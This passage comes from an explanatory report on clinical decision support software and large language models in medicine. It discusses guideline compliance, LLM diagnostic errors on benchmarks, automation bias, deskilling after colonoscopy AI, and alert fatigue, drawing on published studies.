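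They therefore want hospitals to judge compliance over the whole decision process, including the clinician's experience, the patient's wishes and the hospital's facilities as well as the software. The idea comes partly from companies. An old-fashioned compliance officer works through a checklist and marks every irregular case as a fault, but staff in more modern firms also study these cases to find out whether the procedure needs to change. A hospital could likewise record why its doctors depart from a guideline and use the reasons to improve local care.

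On this view, the software has to inform the decision without enforcing any option. It would show all the options it considered, state whether each complies with the guideline and explain why any option does not. For the man with atrial fibrillation who has fallen four times, the screen might list an anticoagulant as compliant and no anticoagulant as non-compliant, with the falls as the reason. It might add similar past cases or published studies. Pardoux and Kerasidou also suggest that the clinician should enter an initial opinion before the software shows anything, to reduce automation bias. In a clinic that lacks a newly recommended drug, staff who repeatedly see the best local treatment marked non-compliant might press the hospital to obtain the drug.

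Pardoux and Kerasidou redefine compliance as how well a decision fits into the overall improvement of care, rather than conformity with standard practice. This is much harder for an inspector to check than whether a prescription matches a guideline, and a doctor could defend almost any departure by claiming that it contributes to better care. Requiring doctors to state their reasons restores some discipline, provided that somebody reads them.

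Kaul and Khurshid argue that an LLM answer based on guidelines can be "merely defensible rather than accurate". They reason that under US malpractice law, following a guideline may clear a doctor of negligence, but departing from one does not in itself show negligence.

The main example comes from a published case report about an 87-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and heart failure. Her feet were swollen, her potassium was low and she often failed to take her medicines. She was taking diltiazem, which can cause swelling. She was also taking furosemide, which removes excess water but lowers potassium, and potassium tablets. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, where they mistake a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribe another drug for it. A recent scan had also shown that her heart was pumping less strongly.

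Her doctor replaced the diltiazem with losartan, reduced the furosemide and switched a third drug to a once-daily version. This treated both the heart condition and the swelling. Given the same facts, OpenEvidence recommended more furosemide and two additional types of heart failure drug, and described this plan as guideline-directed. ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare identified the problem with taking medicines but also missed the prescribing cascade. A doctor can find the cascade only by asking why she was taking each drug, and a heart failure guideline starts instead from the patient's present condition.

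Kaul and Khurshid chose this case to illustrate a fault, so it does not show how common the fault is. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the advice with what later happened to patients, which they seldom do. In an earlier review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of LLMs, Kaul and Khurshid found only 16 reusable tests of treatment decisions that used real outcomes. Most treatment evaluations took guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer, as CPGBench does.

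Kaul and Khurshid also analysed HealthBench Professional, a test with grading criteria written by clinicians. About 86 percent of the criteria on clinical facts and decisions came directly from a guideline or a similar document. In large studies, actual care matched guidelines only 55 to 60 percent of the time. Clinicians may therefore hold an AI system to the guideline more strictly than they hold themselves. This does not mean that their own practice is better, and Kaul and Khurshid accept that some of the difference between practice and guidelines probably comes from outdated training or lack of knowledge.

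### The case for following the rule

Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas since the middle of the twentieth century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. This suggests that doctors' judgement does not generally improve on rules. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and formulas predicted such things as success in training or the course of a mental illness. The formulas matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them.

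*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while the experts were clearly better in only 6 to 16 percent. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, the kind of personal knowledge that might seem to justify departing from a rule. One advantage of a formula is that it gives a patient's age the same weight every time, while a doctor who has just seen one patient bleed may overestimate the risk of bleeding in the next.

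Meehl recognised that some facts justify overriding a formula. If a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The angina of the man with COPD is a similar fact if it makes the recommended drug dangerous. But doctors can also give too much weight to facts that matter less. Arts and colleagues report that doctors mostly depart from the atrial fibrillation guideline by withholding anticoagulants from patients at medium or high risk of stroke, partly because they fear bleeding, although the benefit generally far outweighs that risk. The doctor of the man who has fallen four times may have a good reason to withhold the drug, or may only share this fear.

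Fear of bleeding cannot explain every departure from the guideline. *Improving medical decision making* (Arts, 2016) found that low adherence among Dutch GPs led to overtreatment as well as undertreatment, so some patients were taking anticoagulants that the guideline did not recommend for them. Departures can also be dangerous. *Adherence to guidelines and protocols in the prehospital and emergency care setting*, a 2013 review, cites earlier research that rated 45 percent of deviations as serious or very serious.

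Meehl's and Grove's results apply only partly to guidelines. The studies concerned predictions, and researchers had usually derived the formulas from the outcomes of similar cases. A guideline recommends treatments, and its panel may have had to rely on trials that excluded patients like Boyd's. The research therefore supports using a risk score such as CHA₂DS₂-VA for the kind of patient it was developed on more than it supports giving 12 drugs to a woman with five diseases.

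Forgetting is also a problem for Pardoux and Kerasidou's proposal. A GP who has forgotten the anticoagulant needs one clear reminder. Their system would provide it by showing the compliant option, but it might also show "no anticoagulant" with a plausible reason beside it. A busy GP could then leave the drug out and feel justified.

Showing doctors similar past cases carries a further risk. Records often do not show whether a doctor decided against a drug or forgot to prescribe it. If the Austrian figures held for a hospital's records, most of the past departures from the guideline that the software could cite would result from a lack of knowledge or awareness. A doctor might take them as evidence that colleagues had considered the drug and decided against it.

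The display would also take time. Suppose a GP sees 30 patients a day, the software shows a non-compliant option for 10 of them, and each option takes a minute to read and weigh up. That adds 10 minutes a day, about the length of one consultation. But the software may save time in difficult cases. Konijnendijk and colleagues asked professionals how long they had spent looking for information in a 170-page guideline on child abuse during their latest case. Those with a computerised tool reported an average of 115 minutes, compared with 153 for those without it, though with only 49 respondents the difference was not statistically significant.

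In an ordinary consultation, the GP is more likely to ignore the display. The GPs in Arts and colleagues' trial left 95 percent of the notifications unopened, and the main barriers were lack of time, too many alerts and the software's limitations. Pardoux and Kerasidou warn of mental overload and alert fatigue, and have not tested the design. It looks most useful when the reason for departing from the guideline is a specific fact that the guideline leaves out, such as a second illness or an unavailable drug. For recommendations that doctors mostly forget, showing only the option that follows the guideline would be quicker and would not suggest an excuse.

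### Rigid patterns in language models

The software can suggest a good option outside the guideline only if it detects what is unusual about the patient. An LLM should have an advantage, since it can take account of angina or falls without a rule for them. But in two tests, LLMs often gave the familiar answer even when a detail in the case ruled it out.

Both tests draw on the *Einstellung* effect, in which a familiar method keeps a person from seeing a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water-measuring puzzles. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, a person can measure 100 units by filling the 127-unit jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several puzzles with the same solution, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. Many used the same method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), although 23 − 3 is enough.

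*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, written to provoke inflexible reasoning. Some combine a familiar clue with a fact that makes the usual conclusion impossible. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which normally suggests a bleed in the brain, but this patient has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that a bleed was possible. In other questions, a test result is just past the usual cut-off for treatment, but that cut-off is wrong for the patient. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information before acting.

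The researchers tested models from around the end of 2024 and ran each one 15 times. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 52 percent, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50 percent and OpenAI's o1 at 48 percent. Five doctors averaged 66 percent. One question involved a doubtful blood pressure reading in a patient with amputated limbs, and o1 recommended measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. The models also tended to repeat their wrong answers, so asking again would often not have exposed the error.

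On 20 of the questions, at least three of the five doctors also gave a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 answered nine of those 20 correctly in most of its runs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases in practice, and that they have not formally shown that the questions measure only the *Einstellung* effect.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *MedEinst*, from 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They started with an existing collection of artificial patients and selected those for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable. An LLM then replaced the detail that favoured the correct diagnosis with one that favoured its rival, and left the rest of the case unchanged. Three LLMs checked the pairs, and four doctors reviewed a sample of 1,500 and judged 96 percent valid.

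In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a racing heart and low blood oxygen. A member of his family has had a collapsed lung. In the original case, he has also had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, in which a clot blocks an artery in the lung. The model in the example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

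The test's main measure, the Bias Trap Rate, is the share of a model's correct diagnoses that it wrongly repeats after the change:

Bias Trap Rate = (pairs in which the model correctly diagnoses the original case and gives the same diagnosis for the altered one) ÷ (pairs in which it correctly diagnoses the original case)

| Model | Original case correct | Both cases correct | Bias Trap Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
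| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |

GPT-5 diagnosed the original patient correctly in about 54 of every 100 pairs. For the altered patient in those pairs, it repeated the original diagnosis in 28, switched to the correct one in 16, and gave a third answer in 10. In over 35 percent of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive detail in its reasoning.

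Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to this error because they have learned the usual patterns more thoroughly. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the highest Bias Trap Rates of the five models, but GPT-5 also solved the most complete pairs. Selecting close cases makes the test even harder. A doctor who saw the young man would order a scan before choosing between a collapsed lung and an embolism, while the models had to diagnose him from the description alone.

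Qwen3-32B did somewhat better when it had to check the evidence by listing the patient's findings, looking up what distinguishes the candidate diseases and noting which expected signs were missing. Its Bias Trap Rate fell from 43 to 38 percent, and then to 34 percent when the system could also use what it had stored from a set of similar training cases. Even then, it solved only 24 percent of the pairs completely.

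The models in these two tests had learned from their training text to associate sudden chest pain in young men with a collapsed lung. They were not applying a written guideline too strictly. The anticoagulant program does not account for falls because its written rule does not include them. A programmer who notices that gap can add a line to the rule, but an LLM has no such line to correct.

The two tests date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are weak evidence of current models' error rates. But the problem persisted in 2026, when OpenEvidence and two versions of ChatGPT missed the prescribing cascade.

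A written rule would have helped in the young man's case. Doctors estimate the chance of a pulmonary embolism with the Wells score, which gives 1.5 points for an earlier clot and 1.5 for a heart rate above 100. He has at least 3 points, enough for a blood test for clots even if his doctor first suspects a collapsed lung. If the doctor considers an embolism the most likely explanation, the patient gets 3 more points and would go straight to a scan.

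## Why clinicians accept wrong recommendations

Hospitals that install decision support rely on doctors and nurses to notice when its advice is wrong. AHRQ warns that they do not always notice, because they have biases of their own. Some clinicians accept a wrong recommendation because they lack the knowledge to see the mistake, and others do so for legal reasons. Automation bias also affects clinicians who could have found the mistake. In some experiments, they had given the right answer before they saw the advice.

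### How a wrong recommendation gets through

A man with COPD and angina comes in on a busy afternoon. When his doctor opens his record, the software already recommends a beta agonist. She has not yet considered why he is more breathless, and the recommendation implies that his COPD has got worse.

Her search for evidence then narrows. Without the advice, she might have asked what brings the breathlessness on, or ordered a heart tracing. Now she checks his inhaler technique and his allergies, which only helps her carry out the recommendation. Next, she discounts a conflicting sign. When he mentions that his chest feels tight on the stairs, she puts this down to his lungs, although it could equally be angina. Finally, she feels that others share the responsibility. The hospital approved the software and a pharmacist will see the prescription, so the check she skips seems to be someone else's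 job. She can make an error of omission in much the same way if the software shows no warning about his heart and she assumes there is no problem.

Researchers have tested some of these steps more than others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite two experiments on the search for evidence. In one, doctors examining the bowel moved their eyes less when AI marked growths for them. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from a computer. Budzyń and colleagues also assume that people used to such help feel less responsible for decisions they make without it, but neither experiment shows this.

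Automation bias requires advice from a machine and a user who lets that advice replace a check. It is easy to confuse with anchoring, the pull that any first piece of information has on later judgements. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, even though the number was plainly unrelated to the question. In medicine, a triage nurse's note or a doctor's own first hunch can anchor the doctor's later judgements.

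Anchoring and automation bias often occur together. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring on a system's output as one form of automation bias. Experimenters can partly separate the two by having doctors commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so that the advice isn't the first opinion they encounter. Changing who doctors are told the advice came from is a more direct test, because anchoring should occur regardless of the source.

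### Two ways to measure it

A negative consultation occurs when a clinician changes a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Researchers usually report these as a share of all cases, so a low rate may mean that users are careful or only that the system seldom errs. For example, a doctor might judge 100 cases alone and then again with a system that is wrong in 20 of them. If she was right alone in 15 of those 20 and changed 6 of the correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice, her rate would be 6 percent of all cases, but 40 percent of the 15 cases in which she could have made this mistake.

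The other measure suits numerical estimates:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20 percent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI system estimates 40 percent, and the pathologist settles on 30 percent, the pathologist has given the system's advice a weight of (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means the pathologist adopted it completely. People give other people's advice a weight of about 0.3 on average. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a study in which general practitioners estimated cancer risks with an AI system and gave its advice a weight of about 0.54.

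A weight of 0.5, where the pathologist moves halfway toward the advice, is sensible if the adviser is about as accurate as the pathologist and makes different errors. The weight shows bias only when people give bad advice more influence than they had reason to.

Most of the early research concerned simpler software. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, covering several fields of medicine, found that clinicians changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the software's advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

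### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues used both measures in an experiment in which 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when the sample contains too few tumour cells, and one common method requires at least 25 percent. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with estimates from a working AI model. The model did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

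On average, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI. Without the countdown, their error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, it fell from 15.3 points to 12.2.

For negative consultations, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it and the true value were on the same side of 25 percent, the threshold for a sample being good enough to test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side. A small change is enough to move an estimate of 20 percent across the threshold. The advice improved the average estimate but made experts slightly less accurate at judging whether a sample was good enough to test.

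Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will not always give the same figure, and a small difference can change the answer when the figure is near 25. A second group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many answers change anyway.

In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, though less than when it was better. Their movement towards worse estimates is better evidence of bias than the average weight.

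Time pressure did not make negative consultations more common, with 19 in 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The countdown raised the weight given to the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. The average error in negative consultations was also larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it, but chance could explain this difference because each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. A countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure pathologists face at work, which comes from a backlog of cases.

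Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, and average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when the AI was available. A doctor's confidence in a decision made with AI is therefore a poor sign that the doctor has checked the advice.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, similarly reports that medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu, one of the researchers, explains that experts can check the AI's explanation against what they already know, while beginners may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Experienced doctors are closer to beginners when they ask about a field outside their specialty, as OpenEvidence users often do.

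### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training protects doctors against an LLM's mistakes. The trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can and cannot do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

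Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use their ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

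The group with planted errors scored 73.3 percent on average, and the other group scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases in the group with planted errors and 90.5 percent in the other group.

These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Three of the six vignettes were the same for both groups. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where it would be about twice as large. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, also reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

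The training evidently did not make the physicians immune to automation bias, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because all of them received it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone, or still gained more from the three good recommendations than they lost from the three bad ones. Qazi's group has since tested nudges against the bias (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

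### Whether the source matters

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would lower doctors' scores, so the result may have nothing to do with automation. A doctor who reads a plausible but mistaken note from a colleague may make the same kind of mistake. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, treated a larger gap between the two groups as stronger automation bias. But the gap measures the harm done by wrong advice, and automation bias is only one possible cause.

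Two more groups would show whether automation contributes to the drop in scores. They would read the same recommendations, word for word, but believe that an experienced colleague had written them. One group would get the correct version and the other the version with errors. If the errors lowered scores by 14 points whether doctors credited ChatGPT or the colleague, the cause would be an ordinary weakness for plausible mistakes. If the drop were 14 points with ChatGPT and 10 with the colleague, automation would account for 4 points. Measuring a difference that small would take far more than 44 physicians. A fifth group with no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

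Gaube, Suresh and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Do as AI say* (2021), before doctors had LLMs. Physicians examined chest X-rays along with advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as the work of an AI system. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, though short advice on an X-ray differs from a page of reasoning from ChatGPT.

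*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes a later experiment of this type, in which all the advice was correct. Physicians rated the advice more highly when it was labeled as coming from an AI than from a radiologist. They may therefore be somewhat more willing to believe an AI, but the experiment cannot show whether this leads them into error because it included no wrong advice.

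In another experiment, by contrast, physicians gave less weight to AI than to a conventional test. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients with a suspected urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of an infection, received a test result and estimated it again. Some believed the result came from an AI tool that analyses patient data, and others from a dipstick, a paper strip that doctors dip in urine. The tests were equally accurate, and the physicians knew how accurate they were. The AI group changed their estimates 41 percent less than the dipstick group.

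Doctors have used dipsticks since medical school, while the AI tool was new to them and hypothetical, so the comparison mixes the effect of AI with that of unfamiliarity. It is still evidence against the idea that doctors trust anything more because it is labeled AI.

Huang and colleagues also found that physicians may count the same evidence twice, which could make wrong advice more convincing. Some physicians saw a dipstick result and an AI result after learning that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. The dipstick therefore added no information, yet they adjusted their estimates almost as much as physicians who received two independent results. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics when a positive dipstick accompanied the positive AI result. An LLM could mislead a doctor in the same way by repeating a wrong diagnosis from a referral letter. The doctor would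 see the diagnosis in two places and might count it as confirmed.

So far, the evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors is much stronger than the evidence that it misleads them because it comes from a machine. The difference matters to a hospital choosing a remedy, because a warning that AI can err will do little for a doctor who would have believed the same advice from a colleague.

### When outcomes contradict the system

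In the experiments above, participants did not learn what happened to the patients. Practising doctors often do, so it seems reasonable to expect them to stop following a system once its predictions fail. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

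| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

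In the first experiment, the false labels led the physicians to give the drug to about 10 fewer of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients than of the 30 others. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five fewer "low sensitivity" patients recovered.

In the second experiment the drug did nothing, but the physicians rated it as moderately effective even for the patients who supposedly responded poorly. How often they prescribed it helps explain why. An average physician gave it to about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, of whom 16 recovered. Of the 7 who didn't get it, 5 recovered. The recovery rate was about 70 percent in both groups, but 16 recoveries with the drug look impressive next to 5 without it. To notice that the drug made no difference, the physician would have had to withhold it more often and compare rates instead of counting recoveries.

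Following the advice produced experiences that seemed to confirm it. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the system reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than those who doubted it, which is another reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

The task was much simpler than medical practice. The physicians had no history, examination or test results to compare with the label, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated. Vinas and colleagues think most participants probably assumed it had been, which is a reasonable starting assumption. Doctors in a hospital could also consult published results instead of keeping count in their heads.

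The study also had no group whose labels came from a person. In an earlier version with members of the public, Vinas and colleagues had not said that the labels came from AI, and people followed them in much the same way. The source of a label may therefore matter less than the fact that someone supplied one.

Doctors may struggle to tell from their patients' outcomes which recommendations are wrong, even when the system is predictable. A doctor who follows a program's advice to give anticoagulants to nearly all frail patients has few untreated ones for comparison, and the strokes that the drug prevented don't appear in anyone's record.

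### Whether reliance weakens skill

A clinician must be able to do a task without the system to catch its wrong recommendations. If years of relying on the system weaken that ability, clinicians will catch fewer errors the longer they use it. The best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

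Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors there used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

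This was an observational study, so other changes over those months could have caused the drop. One known change is that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates also fell the most, which would be expected if those rates were partly luck.

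Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4 percent they had achieved before they had AI. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, but loss of unaided skill alone would not obviously explain a lower rate with the software switched on. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients could explain lower rates both with and without AI. Following centres that never introduced AI over the same months would have shown how much of the drop was due to the suspension.

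Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill that took an average of 27 years to build. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days when the software was off. If so, their performance should recover once the software is permanently removed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after they lose access to AI. In their Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers had removed it. The researchers measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

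| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69. The Norwegian results make a loss of that size unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths.

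Pedersen and colleagues point out that both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A drop that disappears once doctors stop using the software would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a small loss, especially among the less experienced doctors, three of whom performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. These doctors were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden some decline.

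Other studies have found no harm either. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software arrived. There too, the doctors may have improved with practice over that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to support a firm conclusion.

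Treatment advice may affect doctors' skills differently from colonoscopy software. A doctor using the colonoscopy software still practices with every examination because they have to look at the whole bowel, whereas one who accepts a recommended prescription can skip the reasoning that led to it. After years of letting software choose between inhalers, a doctor may still know that beta agonists can strain the heart, but may have lost the habit of asking about heart problems.

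## Why clinicians distrust or ignore recommendations

Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that would have helped the patient. Sometimes they have considered the advice and disagree with it. Often they have not read it, because the software has interrupted them so many times for no good reason that they close its messages automatically. Researchers call this alert fatigue.

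### How alert fatigue develops

Suppose a patient once felt nauseated after taking morphine, and a nurse recorded this as an allergy. Years later, a doctor prescribes codeine. Because both drugs are opioids, the software halts the order and shows an allergy warning. But nausea is a common side effect of opioids and rarely a sign of allergy, so the doctor overrides the warning.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at a large hospital in Alabama. The software compared each new prescription with the patient's allergy list. It showed an alert if the list contained the same drug, a drug of the same class, or a drug from the same wider allergen group, such as the antibiotic Bactrim when the prescription was for the water tablet furosemide. Only 9.7 percent of the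 alerts concerned the same drug. In 70 percent, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52 percent they had received it after the allergy was recorded, but the rules did not take this into account. Prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of the alerts.

Other alerts reach the wrong person or appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts doctors to check a new inpatient's list of home medicines. Pharmacists do part of this job, and the alert goes off if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacists have finished.

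Clinicians who see many such alerts learn that dismissing them usually does no harm. Doctors at the Alabama hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often know when a false alert is coming and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option. The habit then extends to the few important alerts, which look the same as the others.

### What a clinician can infer from the next alert

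Even a good alert is usually wrong if it warns of something rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 hospital patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert goes off for 9 of those 10 patients, and also for 99 (10 percent) of the other 990. Of the 108 alerts, 99 (92 percent) are false.

A nurse who knows these figures should put the chance that the next alert is right at 9 in 108, or 1 in 12. That is about eight times the average patient's risk of 1 in 100, which justifies checking on the patient but not starting treatment because of the alert alone. Most nurses, however, have to judge from experience, which can mislead them. The probability that ten alerts in a row are false is (11/12)¹⁰, or about 42 percent, and after such a run a nurse could easily conclude that the alert is useless.

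Checking alerts also takes time. At ten minutes per alert, staff spend two hours for every case of sepsis they find. If they only have time to check a random half of the alerts, they find four or five of the ten cases. A stricter rule might catch only eight cases but give false alarms for just 2 percent of the other patients, for a total of about 28 alerts. If staff checked all 28, they would find all eight cases, so the less sensitive rule would protect more patients.

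### How many overrides are mistakes

In a systematic review cited by Masud and colleagues, the share of allergy alerts that clinicians overrode ranged from 44 to 97 percent. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found average override rates between 46 and 96 percent. Expert reviewers judged 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate can reflect either careless doctors or bad alerts.

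Some hospitals have much lower override rates. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* covers 46,212 medication alerts from Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 22 percent of alerts in the emergency room and 29 percent in outpatient clinics. Better-chosen alerts or hospital rules about overrides could explain the lower rates.

A doctor who overrides a warning has not always ignored it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at another Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) or adjust the dose as recommended (27 percent). If those reasons were sincere, in most of the overrides the doctor prescribed the drug and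 also heeded the warning. The Alabama doctors' remarks about default options are a reason to doubt that sincerity.

Better evidence of fatigue is that prescribers at the Alabama hospital responded to different alerts in almost the same way. They overrode 98.5 percent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 percent of the rest. They overrode 98.9 percent when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8 percent when the record showed no earlier use, although prescribers who read the alerts would presumably worry more about a first dose.

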